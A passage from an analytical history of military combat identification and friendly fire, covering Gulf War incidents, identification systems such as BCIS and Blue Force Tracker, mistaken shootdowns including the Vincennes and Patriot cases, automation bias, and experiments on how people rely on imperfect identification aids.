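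However, most incidents had several causes, and correcting any one of them might have been enough. *Avoiding Fratricide* cites a computer simulation of land combat in which perfect identification eliminated friendly fire, even though the simulated crews still made other mistakes. Perfect knowledge of everyone's position also eliminated it. Supporters of each remedy could therefore claim that it would prevent 75 percent of incidents, and both could be right. Misidentification was the main cause of 15 of the 58 incidents, but perfect recognition could probably have stopped more than that.

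The simulation sets an upper limit that no real recogniser would reach, because its crews always knew which side a vehicle was on, while recognition software could at best identify a vehicle's model. A recogniser in a tank or aircraft also cannot stop a weapon that goes astray after launch. In the Gulf, a Maverick missile that malfunctioned in flight killed seven Marines and an artillery round that burst too early killed a soldier, together accounting for eight of the 35 deaths.

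### A last check or a replacement

A recogniser with a known error rate could reduce friendly fire or greatly increase it, depending on how crews used it. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that 90 percent reliability would be adequate if the recogniser served as a last check, but disastrous if it replaced human eyes and common sense, which already prevent most potential incidents.

Suppose 1,000 friendly vehicles pass through gunners' sights during a battle, and the crews' ordinary checks stop them from firing at all but ten. The crews are then given a device that correctly recognises 90 percent of friends. If they keep making their own checks, use the device on the ten vehicles they would otherwise attack, and obey it, they attack only one. If they give up their own checks and rely on the device alone, they attack 100.

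The benefit disappears if the device makes crews less careful. If they hold fire on only 900 of the 1,000 vehicles after their own checks, the device has to examine the other 100. It misses ten, so there are as many attacks as there were without it.

Steinweg thought crews needed a technological check because human judgement fails under stress. He cited research showing that performance falls by about 25 percent for each day without sleep, and that soldiers can still load and fire long after their judgement has deteriorated. A device does not get tired, but an exhausted crew may be the most likely to accept its identifications, whether right or wrong.

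Two systems used together can also be much safer than either alone, but the benefit depends on whether they fail independently. The chance that a friend fails both checks is

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

In the Office of Technology Assessment's example, two systems each wrongly class 10 percent of friends as hostile. If their errors are independent, both systems would misidentify the same ten friends out of 1,000, leaving those ten in danger.

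Suppose instead that battle damage makes both systems fail on some of the same vehicles, so that the second system fails to catch half of the first system's errors. Both would then fail on 0.10 × 0.50, or 5 percent, of friends, putting 50 in danger instead of ten. The second system could still be 90 percent reliable overall if it failed on only 50 of the 900 friends that the first had classed correctly. Separate tests would therefore not show whether the failures were linked, and testers would have to try both systems on the same vehicles, including damaged ones.

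### When most contacts are friendly

Even a small error rate can be dangerous when there are few enemies. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that, in exercises with the technology of the time, a few percent of the targets identified as hostile were friendly. It thought this might be acceptable in a struggle for survival between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. In a smaller war, where most of the aircraft would be American or allied, the same technology could cause as many losses as the enemy.

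For example, a system assessing 1,000 contacts might misidentify 2 percent of friends as hostile and 2 percent of enemies as friendly.

| Friends among 1,000 contacts | Friends declared hostile | Enemies declared hostile | Share of "hostile" contacts that are friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 490 | 2% (10 of 500) |
| 800 | 16 | 196 | 8% (16 of 212) |
| 950 | 19 | 49 | 28% (19 of 68) |

The system is equally accurate in every row. Between the first row and the last, the number of endangered friends rises from 10 to 19, while the number of correctly identified enemies falls from 490 to 49. In general, if *f* is the share of friends among the contacts and *e* is the error rate,

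share of "hostile" contacts that are friends = f × e / [f × e + (1 − f) × (1 − e)]

If the system misidentified 10 percent of friends and 10 percent of enemies, then among 950 friends and 50 enemies it would declare 95 friends and 45 enemies hostile. About two-thirds of its "hostile" labels would be wrong, although it would have classified 90 percent of all contacts correctly. In a test with equal numbers of friends and enemies, only 10 percent of the "hostile" labels would be wrong, and that result would badly mislead a commander whose forces greatly outnumbered the enemy.

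An independent query system could serve as a second check. If it cleared 90 percent of the 19 friends in the last row of the table, and no enemy could imitate the coded reply, about two friends and 49 enemies would remain. The share of friends would fall from 28 to about 4 percent.

### The cost of caution

Forces could avoid nearly all friendly fire by shooting only when they were certain a target was hostile, but the enemy would then kill more of them. The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated this tradeoff with a curve. As precautions become stricter, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise. Total losses fall to a minimum and then rise. The curve was schematic, so a commander could not use it to find the minimum.

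An infantry officer who had served in Vietnam told Shrader he would accept up to 5 percent casualties from his own artillery during an assault, because stopping the guns sooner would let the enemy recover and shoot back. He thought it better to lose 5 percent to his own side's fire and 5 percent to the enemy's than 15 percent to the enemy's alone. These figures were one officer's unmeasured judgement, but his reasoning explains why a commander might knowingly accept some friendly fire.

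Trying to avoid friendly fire can also give the enemy information. In the night battle in which American cruisers shelled the destroyer Duncan, the American admiral ordered his ships to cease fire and flash their recognition lights. Firing stopped for four minutes. The Japanese commander had hesitated to shoot back because he suspected that other Japanese ships were attacking him by mistake, but the lights showed him that the ships were American.

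Some critics said that excessive caution had led to an American's death in the Gulf as well. They alleged that strict identification rules had allowed an Iraqi fighter to escape early in the air campaign, and that it later shot down an American jet. The Defense Department was uncertain, but believed that a missile fired from the ground had destroyed the jet.

Combining checks has a similar drawback. Suppose two recognisers each mistake 10 percent of enemies for friends, their errors are independent, and crews fire only when both report an enemy. The crews would then hold fire on 19 percent of enemies, up from 10 percent with one recogniser. A query system adds fewer of these errors, provided the enemy cannot produce the right reply, but the query takes time.

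How much caution is worthwhile depends on the danger to the shooter. In many of the Gulf incidents, the Iraqis could not even see the Americans who were firing, so looking for a few more seconds would have carried little risk. At least one civilian analyst suggested slower, more deliberate attacks in such situations. The Army replied that speed keeps total casualties low, and that soldiers cannot switch between two ways of fighting on command. The Office of Technology Assessment thought more cautious rules deserved consideration, but acknowledged that a slower advance might have let the Iraqi forces escape encirclement.

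The Army wanted equipment that could identify friends quickly enough that crews would not have to fight more slowly. In the near term, it chose a query-and-reply device for vehicles, which needed little further research. Non-cooperative identification, which requires no reply from the target, was perhaps even less developed for ground targets than the radar methods were for aircraft. The Army therefore did not turn first to automatic target recognition in response to the Gulf War deaths, although those deaths had given the technology's developers a new reason to pursue it.

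## 1988 to 2003: identification systems and mistaken shootdowns

### A radio query for tanks

After the Gulf War, the Army chose the Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS) for its vehicles. When a gunner fired his laser to measure the distance to a target, the system automatically sent a coded radio query in the same direction. A friendly vehicle with the same equipment sent back a coded reply, and an alarm alerted its crew to the query. According to Larsen, the gunner got one of three results: friend, if the reply came from the right direction and distance; possible friend, if only the direction matched; or unknown, if no reply came. The Army required the system to add less than a second to the time a crew needed to fire.

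The query used millimetre waves, at about 38 gigahertz, because it had to reach one vehicle without also reaching its neighbours. The width of a radio beam, in radians, is roughly

beam width = wavelength / width of antenna

At 38 gigahertz the wavelength is about 8 millimetres, so an antenna half a metre wide produces a beam about one degree wide, or roughly 30 metres across at a distance of 2 kilometres. The Mark XII system on aircraft sends its queries at 1.03 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 29 centimetres. At that wavelength the same antenna would produce a beam 33 degrees wide, or more than a kilometre across at the same distance. Every friendly vehicle inside the beam might reply. The Defense Science Board (1996), an expert panel that advises the Pentagon, found this a compelling reason not to put Mark XII sets in tanks.

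Even the narrower query could reach more than one vehicle. Larsen gives its coverage as 22.5 mils to each side (a mil is 1/6,400 of a circle), or about 44 metres at a range of 2 kilometres. A gunner aiming at an enemy tank at that range could therefore get a reply from a friendly one 30 metres to its side. Comparing distances would expose the mistake only if one tank was clearly further away than the other. Larsen listed this as a weakness in close fighting. Crews most need an identification device there, because knowing roughly where friendly forces are no longer helps.

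Larsen put the system's performance at 90 percent, but the number of sets was a bigger limit. The Army planned to buy 1,520, while a typical corps of three heavy divisions had 3,977 tanks, guns, helicopters and other weapon systems that could use one. If the Army had spread the sets at random, the chance that both the shooter and a friendly target had one, and that it worked, would have been

(1,520 / 3,977)² × 0.9 = 0.13

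The system would have protected friendly vehicles in about one encounter in eight. Planners could raise that share by equipping whole units that were likely to fight side by side, and Larsen wrote his monograph largely to help them choose those units.

### Trials and cancellation

Congress worried that the Army would buy a stopgap and later have to discard it. By late 1994 the order had shrunk to 200 sets. The next year, GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* criticised a plan to buy 115 more for a trial, because Army officials had told the auditors that they needed only 45 of them. The Defense Science Board, however, wanted at least 100 sets for the trial.

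| Plan | Sets | Cost | Cost per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1,520 | $100 million | $66,000 |
| 1994 | 200 | $25 million | $125,000 |
| 1995 | 115 more | $23.4 million | $203,000 |
| 2001 | 16,414 | $918.5 million | $56,000 |

The last row covers money that the Army had not yet found, and includes some running costs.

The trial began in 1996 and compared four kinds of system, which Garamone (1999) describes in *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*. The first kind, which included BCIS, aimed a query at the target. The second broadcast the target's position in all directions, so that any friendly vehicle there could reply "don't shoot me". The third kept a map of friendly positions up to date. The fourth was non-cooperative recognition.

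The two systems that officials considered most promising both relied on cooperation from the friendly side. One was BCIS, which worked through smoke, fog, dust and rain. Soldiers also used it to query the vehicles around them and get a better picture of the battlefield, which the testers had not expected. The other was a data link that showed pilots where friendly ground troops were. It let pilots attack on their first pass over a target, which they had previously used to check what the target was. Garamone's article quotes officials who ran the trial and gives no error rates, so it is weak evidence of how well either system would have worked in war.

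The Army ended BCIS for budget reasons. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001) reported that the Army had committed $132.4 million to it by the end of fiscal year 2000. According to Inside Defense, the Pentagon's inspector general recommended stopping production until the Army could show that it could afford the programme. In December 2001, StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2001) listed BCIS among 17 programmes that the Army had ended to pay for a new, more mobile force. The U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification (R-2 Exhibit)* (2003) shows no development money for BCIS in 2002 or 2003, and $3.5 million in 2004, mostly to pass the technology on to future vehicles.

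### Maps of friendly positions

The main competitor to BCIS was a shared map. Its supporters told the Defense Science Board that better knowledge of everyone's position would solve 90 percent of the problem at a lower cost. BCIS supporters replied that their system was the complete solution and was ready, while the map was too far in the future. The board thought BCIS would be the best choice if the Army had to decide immediately, but the Army didn't have to, so the board recommended more testing.

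The board also found that the Pentagon was spending 10 to 20 times as much on situational awareness (knowing where friendly and enemy forces are) as on identification in the narrow sense. The board approved of this emphasis because commanders can use that knowledge for much more than preventing friendly fire. The RAND study of the Army's training battles also supported it, since most of the shooters who hit a friendly vehicle had lacked information about friendly positions.

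The Army's shared map was called Force XXI Battle Command, Brigade and Below, and its satellite version became known as Blue Force Tracker. Each equipped vehicle found its position with a Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver and sent it by radio or satellite to all the others, where a computer displayed it on a screen. GAO reported in 2000 that the Army ranked the system as a high priority.

Troops used the system in Iraq and Afghanistan before the Army had finished testing it. *Force XXI Battle Command, Brigade and Below/Blue Force Tracker (FBCB2/BFT) Block I*, an assessment by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), reports that troops praised it and that commanders spent less time asking units where they were. The Army required 500 hours between serious failures, but the computer averaged 346, and only 96 to 113 with its radios and other government equipment included.

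A shared map is also a risky basis for a decision to fire. It shows only vehicles that have the equipment, so an area that looks empty may contain an ally. Positions also go out of date. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour may be a kilometre from its symbol if its last report is two minutes old. The gunner still has to decide whether the tank in his sight is the one on the map.

As the United States prepared to invade Iraq in 2003, Stars and Stripes reported that GPS was becoming standard and that some armoured vehicles had the shared map. The US Army was producing panels for allied forces without the map. The panels measured 24 by 30 inches, attached with Velcro and changed how a vehicle looked through a thermal sight. Four NATO countries had begun to build a common query system, but did not plan to demonstrate it until that autumn.

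### Where recognition software stood

Software that recognises targets without their cooperation stayed mostly in research during these years. In 1996 the Defense Science Board called it an active field of research and development, and said most people considered it a longer-term solution for ground targets. It was expensive to add to existing sensors, and many methods worked only in limited conditions. The board wanted a more aggressive research programme if more money became available.

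Most of the planned spending on identification was for query systems, with the Mark XII accounting for about half of the total. The largest item, at more than $200 million, was equipment to let 450 F/A-18 fighters query other aircraft. In the Gulf War, pilots could fire at an unseen aircraft only if it had not answered a friendly query, something positively indicated that it was hostile, and another source, such as a radar aircraft, agreed. The F/A-18 lacked the equipment to meet these rules, so it could not take part in fights with unseen aircraft.

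The board expected machines to combine more of this evidence. It wrote that the burden on people was "becoming excessive" and that forces had to pursue automated procedures.

### Rule-based machines in four shootdowns

Automated identification equipment played a part in four mistaken shootdowns between 1988 and 2003, but none of them involved machine learning. The ship's combat system, the aircraft queries and the Patriot missile battery all sorted contacts by rules that engineers had written. The incidents therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a learned classifier would be wrong. Nor can they be used to estimate how many mistakes the same equipment prevented, because they are known only through having ended in disaster.

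These shootdowns are still useful evidence of how people act on a machine's output when they have little time. Operators see a learned classifier's label much as they see a rule-based system's, as a word or symbol on a screen, and usually cannot see how the machine produced it.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airport. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracking, identification and missile control. A Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's recollections with the data the ship's computers had recorded.

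The recordings showed a climbing aircraft sending a civilian transponder code, but an operator reported a military code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought he had probably left his query equipment set to the airport's distance after the Airbus had flown on, so it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight, which was running late. The Airbus did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

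In the last minutes, some of the crew made a second mistake by reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when the recordings show that it was still climbing. Aegis displayed the aircraft's altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare several readings during a gun battle to work out whether it was going up or down. The captain fired two missiles about seven minutes after the Airbus took off, killing all 290 people on board.

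Aegis had therefore recorded the correct code and altitude, but the crew believed otherwise. The investigation blamed stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected. Ding (2024) accepts that people made errors but puts more weight on the software, arguing that decisions by procurement officials and contractors during its development were central to how it contributed to the accident. The two explanations are compatible, since a stressed crew is more likely to misread a display that makes a climb hard to see.

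According to the Defense Science Board, the shootdown was one of the events that increased interest in identifying aircraft without their cooperation. Jet engine modulation, for example, might have distinguished the Airbus from a fighter. It is doubtful that this would have saved the aircraft, because the ship's crew already had correct evidence and did not act on it.

### The Black Hawks over Iraq

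On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where American and allied forces were enforcing a no-fly zone. All 26 people on board died. The Air Force's accident investigation examined four checks that had failed before the pilots themselves decided to fire.

The first was the flight schedule. The F-15 pilots believed that no friendly aircraft would enter the zone before they had searched it, but Army helicopters often entered first. The second was an AWACS radar aircraft, whose controllers were responsible for tracking all the aircraft. The controllers had spoken to the helicopter crews and marked the helicopters as friendly on their screens, but lost track of them when they flew among mountains. When the lead F-15 pilot reported a contact, a controller answered that he had nothing on radar there.

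The pilots then queried the helicopters electronically in two modes. In one, the helicopters were still sending the code for Turkey, where they had taken off, instead of the code for Iraq. The lead pilot recalled getting a friendly reply in the other, encrypted mode for about a second before it stopped. Investigators could not fully explain why.

The last check was visual. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters and identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-designed type that Iraq used. The Black Hawks were carrying external fuel tanks, which made them look more like the stub-winged Hind. The second pilot reported seeing two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation of the type. About eight minutes had passed since the first radar contact, so lack of time was a much weaker excuse than it had been on the Vincennes.

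Four checks sound very safe. If each failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. But here each failure made the next more likely. By the time the pilots looked at the helicopters, the schedule, the controller and the query had all led them to expect an enemy. If the first check fails one time in ten, and each later check then fails half the time, the chance that all four fail is

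0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125

With these invented figures, the risk is one in 80, or 125 times as high as with independent checks.

After the shootdown, General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, directed the services to use the Mark XII fully and monitor its performance. The Defense Science Board heard conflicting accounts of how well the system worked and called for a thorough evaluation on the bench and in the field. The board gave priority to making the existing sets work over expensive improvements.

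### Two aircraft that Patriot labelled as missiles

When the services tested joint engagement zones for Patriot and friendly fighters in the early 1990s, simulated losses to friendly fire exceeded 30 percent in some cases. The Defense Science Board wrote that the figures were too high to take seriously in absolute terms, but concluded that forces could not make such a complex arrangement work without practice.

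The Army had bought Patriot as a defence against aircraft, but after 1991 used it mainly against ballistic missiles. Its radar follows an object, and its software classifies the object as an aircraft or some kind of missile by comparing its movement with stored criteria. Operators see these classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whether Patriot's software labelled an object as an aircraft or a missile mattered more than which side it belonged to. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Its crews were there to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. An aircraft that the software labelled correctly was therefore fairly safe, even if nobody knew which side it was on, but a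 missile label allowed the crew to fire.

The first friendly aircraft to be misidentified was a British Tornado, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. The Register (2004) quotes the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, which confirms that the battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Both crew members died.

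The Ministry's summary traces the error to criteria that were too broad. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, instead of only those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado matched that definition as it descended towards its base. The battery queried the aircraft but got no reply. Investigators thought the Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power without warning its crew. A simpler, unencrypted query might have given the battery a second chance to identify the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

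Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to their battalion headquarters, which might have known about the returning Tornados. They had about a minute to decide. According to the Ministry, the software would probably have changed the label if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing.

On 2 April another Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. This time the software had labelled the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that Patriot crews had kept their launchers on standby, unable to fire, after the loss of the Tornado. When the supposed missile appeared, the battalion ordered the battery to ready its launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they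 were ready.

The crews therefore played different parts in the two shootdowns. In the first, the crew had time to reject the label but accepted it. In the second, according to Scharre, an order that its sender may have meant as preparation removed the last barrier to an automatic launch. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

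### The coded reply and the isolated battery

The Defense Science Board found in 2005 that Mode 4, the encrypted part of the Mark XII system, had "performed very poorly" in the war. The board was not surprised, because many training exercises had shown the same problem, but it was puzzled that the defect had never received enough support for a lasting repair. Nine years earlier, it had recommended making the existing equipment work.

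The board's full report is classified. According to its public summary, investigators often lacked the data to establish exactly why a reply failed, so the public cannot tell how many failures were caused by a broken transponder, a wrong code or interference. The board recommended fixing Mode 4 and giving returning aircraft safe corridors to protect them when the electronics failed. Cold War commanders had used such corridors for the same reason.

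The isolated battery that fired on the Tornado was an extreme example of a wider problem. Patriot, AWACS and Aegis did not routinely share and combine what their radars detected, although the board wrote that people tend to assume they do. The communication links and the means of matching one radar's tracks with another's did not yet exist. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. One radar's mistake could therefore go uncorrected even when another radar had tracked the same aircraft throughout its return flight.

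### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, the threat it was there to stop. Crews fired at all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

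Patriot looks very safe or very dangerous depending on the measure. It destroyed two aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. However, US Patriot units engaged only 11 targets, and those two aircraft were 18 percent of them. The Army was rightly more concerned about the second figure, because it measures how often a decision to fire was wrong.

Fixing this with better classification alone would also be hard because there were so many friendly flights. With nine real missiles, keeping friendly hits below 1 percent of engagements would allow no more than about 0.09 expected mistaken engagements in the whole war, or one in roughly 450,000 flights. Testers could hardly confirm such a low rate by experiment, particularly since about 60 batteries might each observe the same aircraft, which the board estimated could produce millions of observations.

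### What the crews had learned

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, was worried that Patriot operators had shown an "absolute trust in automation", and in 2004 he asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how this had come about. John Hawley, a psychologist at the laboratory, and his colleagues read the investigation reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Hawley summarises their answer in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). MANPRINT was the Army's programme for making equipment suit the soldiers who use it.

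Hawley traced the problem to the system's design. Over 25 years, engineers had automated one task after another to deal with faster and more complicated threats, until operators who had once controlled the engagement mostly supervised a computer. They were supposed to handle whatever the computer could not, but the designers had paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether a person could do them.

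Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the information did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had made its users more confident in it. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Many users believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

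Training did little to correct that belief. Crews repeated standard drills until they could do them quickly, and the Army judged them on those drills, but they had little practice with confusing situations. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled engagements had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Army investigators called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

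Hawley concluded that the crews showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. He did not mainly blame them, because they had largely done what the Army had taught them. His explanation is plausible, but it rests on two incidents and a general picture of the Patriot force. He did not compare these crews with others who had seen a false label and held their fire, so he could not measure how much the bias contributed, which laboratory experiments are better suited to do.

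Ding disagrees about the underlying cause. He argues that better organisation and culture in the Army could not have prevented the computer's malfunction, which he attributes to a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. This explains well why the computer mislabelled the Tornado, but Hawley's account better explains why nobody challenged the label. Hawley, too, traced some of the trouble to decisions software engineers had made many years earlier.

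### More automation or more control

The Defense Science Board and Hawley both recommended giving operators more control over Patriot. The board wanted new software, displays and training to support this, including simulated battles with surprises. It acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. The problem in 2003 was that crews used a method suited to such an attack when nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

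More human control would also have carried risks. A crew that spends longer checking each label may let a real missile through, and a crew that wrongly dismisses an anti-radiation missile may be killed by it. Requiring a person's approval is not enough either, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had the power to refuse. Under Hawley's stricter standard, soldiers had to make the final decision themselves, and uncritical agreement with the computer did not count as control. To meet that standard, the isolated crew would also have needed evidence besides the label, such as a working link to headquarters or a warning that friendly aircraft were returning.

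Before the war, Patriot's developers had looked mainly for technical ways to reduce misidentifications, including, according to Hawley, greater use of artificial intelligence and non-cooperative target recognition. A better classifier might well have labelled the Tornado correctly. But most crews did not know that the system made such errors, and they had not been trained to recognise the ones that remained.

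## From 2000: experiments on people who use imperfect identification aids

Giving operators more control over a weapon prevents mistakes only if they can tell when the machine is wrong. The shootdowns of 1988 to 2003 could not show how often people can do this. Psychologists tried to measure it by giving volunteers an identification aid with a known error rate and counting the volunteers' mistakes.

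Misuse of an identification aid means relying on it too much, for example by accepting a wrong label without checking, and automation bias leads to it. Disuse means ignoring the aid when its advice would have helped, as when a soldier switches off a useful system because its false alarms annoy him.

### Students searching for camouflaged soldiers

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues measured both misuse and disuse in one experiment (*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 2001). They showed 91 college students 226 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time.

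Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability, with rates of 0.27 and 0.13. This is worrying because a poor aid creates many more chances for misuse. An aid that is right 60 percent of the time is wrong on about 90 of the 226 slides, while one that is right 90 percent of the time is wrong on about 23. A student who accepted the same share of wrong answers from both would accept about four times as many from the worse aid.

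The students were in no danger and only had to find a soldier, not decide whose side he was on. The experiment therefore shows that people follow bad advice about what is in a picture, but it does not measure how often they would shoot a soldier on their own side because of it.

### Live fire at friendly and enemy targets

Timothy Kogler of the US Army Research Laboratory ran a more realistic test for his master's thesis at Virginia Tech, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003). Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition from M16A2 rifles at pop-up silhouettes 75 to 200 metres away. In each run, five silhouettes in the standard US camouflage pattern counted as friends and ten in a tiger-stripe pattern counted as threats. Each silhouette stayed up for three to four seconds or until a bullet hit it.

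The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light, the last being close to dusk. In some runs the rifle also had a simulated query device. The shooter pressed a switch, and a headset played either "friend" or "unknown". Both versions of the device answered "unknown" for all ten threats. The 100 percent reliable version answered "friend" for all five friends, while the 60 percent version answered "friend" for three and "unknown" for the other two. Kogler told the soldiers before each run which version they had.

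These are the averages per run, calculated from the individual scores that Kogler published.

| Light through goggles | Friends shot at (of 5): no aid | 60% aid | 100% aid | Threats missed (of 10): no aid | 60% aid | 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. With the clearest goggles and no aid, four soldiers shot at none of the five friends and two shot at all of them.

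The aid's reliability had a strong effect on the number of friends shot at (F(2, 22) = 38.5, p < 0.001), and visibility had a smaller one (F(2, 22) = 8.2, p = 0.002). *F* compares the differences between conditions with the random variation in the scores, and *p* is the probability of differences at least that large if the conditions made no difference. The two effects also interacted (F(4, 44) = 3.1, p = 0.024), because the aid helped most when visibility was worst. In Kogler's pairwise comparisons, the 60 percent aid was clearly better than no aid only with the darkest goggles. With the other two pairs of goggles, the soldiers shot at about half as many friends when they had the aid, but chance could explain a difference of that size among 12 people.

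Soldiers took an average of 3.3 seconds to fire at a threat with the aid and 3.4 seconds without it, although the query alone took 1.9 seconds. Kogler had expected the aid to slow them down. Its reliability had no significant effect on reaction time (p = 0.27) or on the number of threats missed (p = 0.29). Soldiers lost the target after four seconds, so the reaction times leave out any slower shots. Such delays would have increased the number of missed threats, but the aid did not increase that number.

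### Did the soldiers check the aid?

Kogler saw signs of misuse in these results. After each run, he asked the soldiers how much they had relied on their own eyes. With the 60 percent aid, this reported reliance fell from an average of roughly 60 percent with the clearest goggles to about 25 percent with the darkest. This agrees with earlier experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray, in which people used automation only when they trusted it more than themselves. Kogler argued that soldiers who could barely see relied on the aid and therefore shot at the friends it had failed to recognise.

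According to the individual scores, no soldier shot at more than two friends in any run with the 60 percent aid. This suggests that they all held fire when the aid answered "friend", and that any friends they shot at were among the two labelled "unknown". If so, a more direct test is to compare how they treated those two with how they treated friends when they had no aid.

| Light through goggles | Share of friends shot at with no aid | Share of "unknown" friends shot at with the 60% aid |
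|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% (20 of 60) | 38% (9 of 24) |
| 10% | 37% (22 of 60) | 50% (12 of 24) |
| 2% | 68% (41 of 60) | 71% (17 of 24) |

The aid protected the friends it recognised, and the soldiers were only slightly more likely to shoot at a friend it had missed than at one they had to judge without it. This is close to the result expected if the aid and the soldiers' own judgement were independent checks, and there is little sign that the soldiers stopped looking. Each figure in the last column comes from 24 targets, however, so the experiment could have missed a small increase in carelessness.

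The soldiers' ability to catch the aid's errors therefore depended largely on how well they could see. They held fire on 15 of the 24 friends that the aid had missed when they wore clear goggles, but on only seven when they wore the darkest ones.

Several features of the test probably made the 60 percent aid look safer than it would be in battle. The soldiers knew exactly how reliable it was. Nobody was shooting back, so they could wait without danger. The silhouettes also stayed in the same positions for three runs at a time, and in two of the three sets the run with the 60 percent aid came right after the run with the perfect aid. Soldiers could therefore have remembered where some of the friendly silhouettes were.

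Soldiers using the 100 percent reliable aid fired at none of the 180 friendly targets, which mostly shows that soldiers obey the answer "friend" when they know it is always right. Kogler cited an earlier estimate that the real device's hardware was nearly 99 percent reliable, but expected much lower reliability in use because batteries run down and some allies would have no transponder.

### What an "unknown" answer is worth

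Researchers at the University of Toronto and Canada's defence research agency studied the same kind of device in computer simulations. They focused mainly on the "unknown" answer, which could mean a friend or an enemy. Bryant (2009) summarises three of their experiments in *Combat Identification (15au)*.

Earlier studies lacked a good way to determine how much a person ought to rely on an aid. Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands took one from signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for a shooter's mistakes, sensitivity (how well the shooter can tell friends from enemies) and response bias (how readily the shooter fires when the evidence is unclear). Researchers can calculate the best response bias for a given aid and compare it with the bias people actually show.

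Suppose that shooting a friend is *C* times as bad as letting an enemy go. After an "unknown" answer, the shooter should fire only if

P(view | enemy) / P(view | friend) > C × P(friend | "unknown") / P(enemy | "unknown")

The left side measures how much more typical the view through the sight is of an enemy than of a friend. In an invented example with 100 friends and 100 enemies, an aid that recognises 60 percent of friends returns "unknown" for 40 friends and all 100 enemies, so the last fraction is 0.4. If *C* is 5, the shooter should hold fire unless the view is at least twice as typical of an enemy. With an aid that recognises 90 percent of friends, the fraction falls to 0.1, and the shooter can fire even if the view is almost twice as typical of a friend. A shooter who treats the 60 percent aid like the 90 percent aid is relying on it too much.

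In the first Toronto experiment, people were poor at estimating how reliable the aid was. They trusted it more if they believed it was reliable, and relied on it more if they trusted it. When the researchers told them its true reliability, both their trust and their reliance became appropriate. In the second experiment, changing how the aid was activated and how it displayed its answer affected people's trust but generally not their reliance.

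The third experiment tested ways to display the aid's reliability. People relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol gave both the identification and its reliability than when the two appeared separately. A symbol that faded as reliability fell also helped them tell friends from enemies. Bryant's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it cannot be used to estimate how many friendly lives a better display might save.

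Telling soldiers a reliability figure would also be harder in war than in a laboratory, because the chance that an "unknown" target is a friend depends on how many friends are nearby as well as on the device. In Kogler's test, the 60 percent aid labelled 12 targets "unknown", and 2 of them were friends. With ten friends and five threats, it would have labelled four friends and all five threats "unknown".

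### A warning that did not help

Knowing about a fault in an identification aid is useful only if the user can correct for it. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested whether people could do so with a hand-held map of friendly positions. Volunteers played an infantry soldier in a first-person computer simulation and tried to shoot only enemies.

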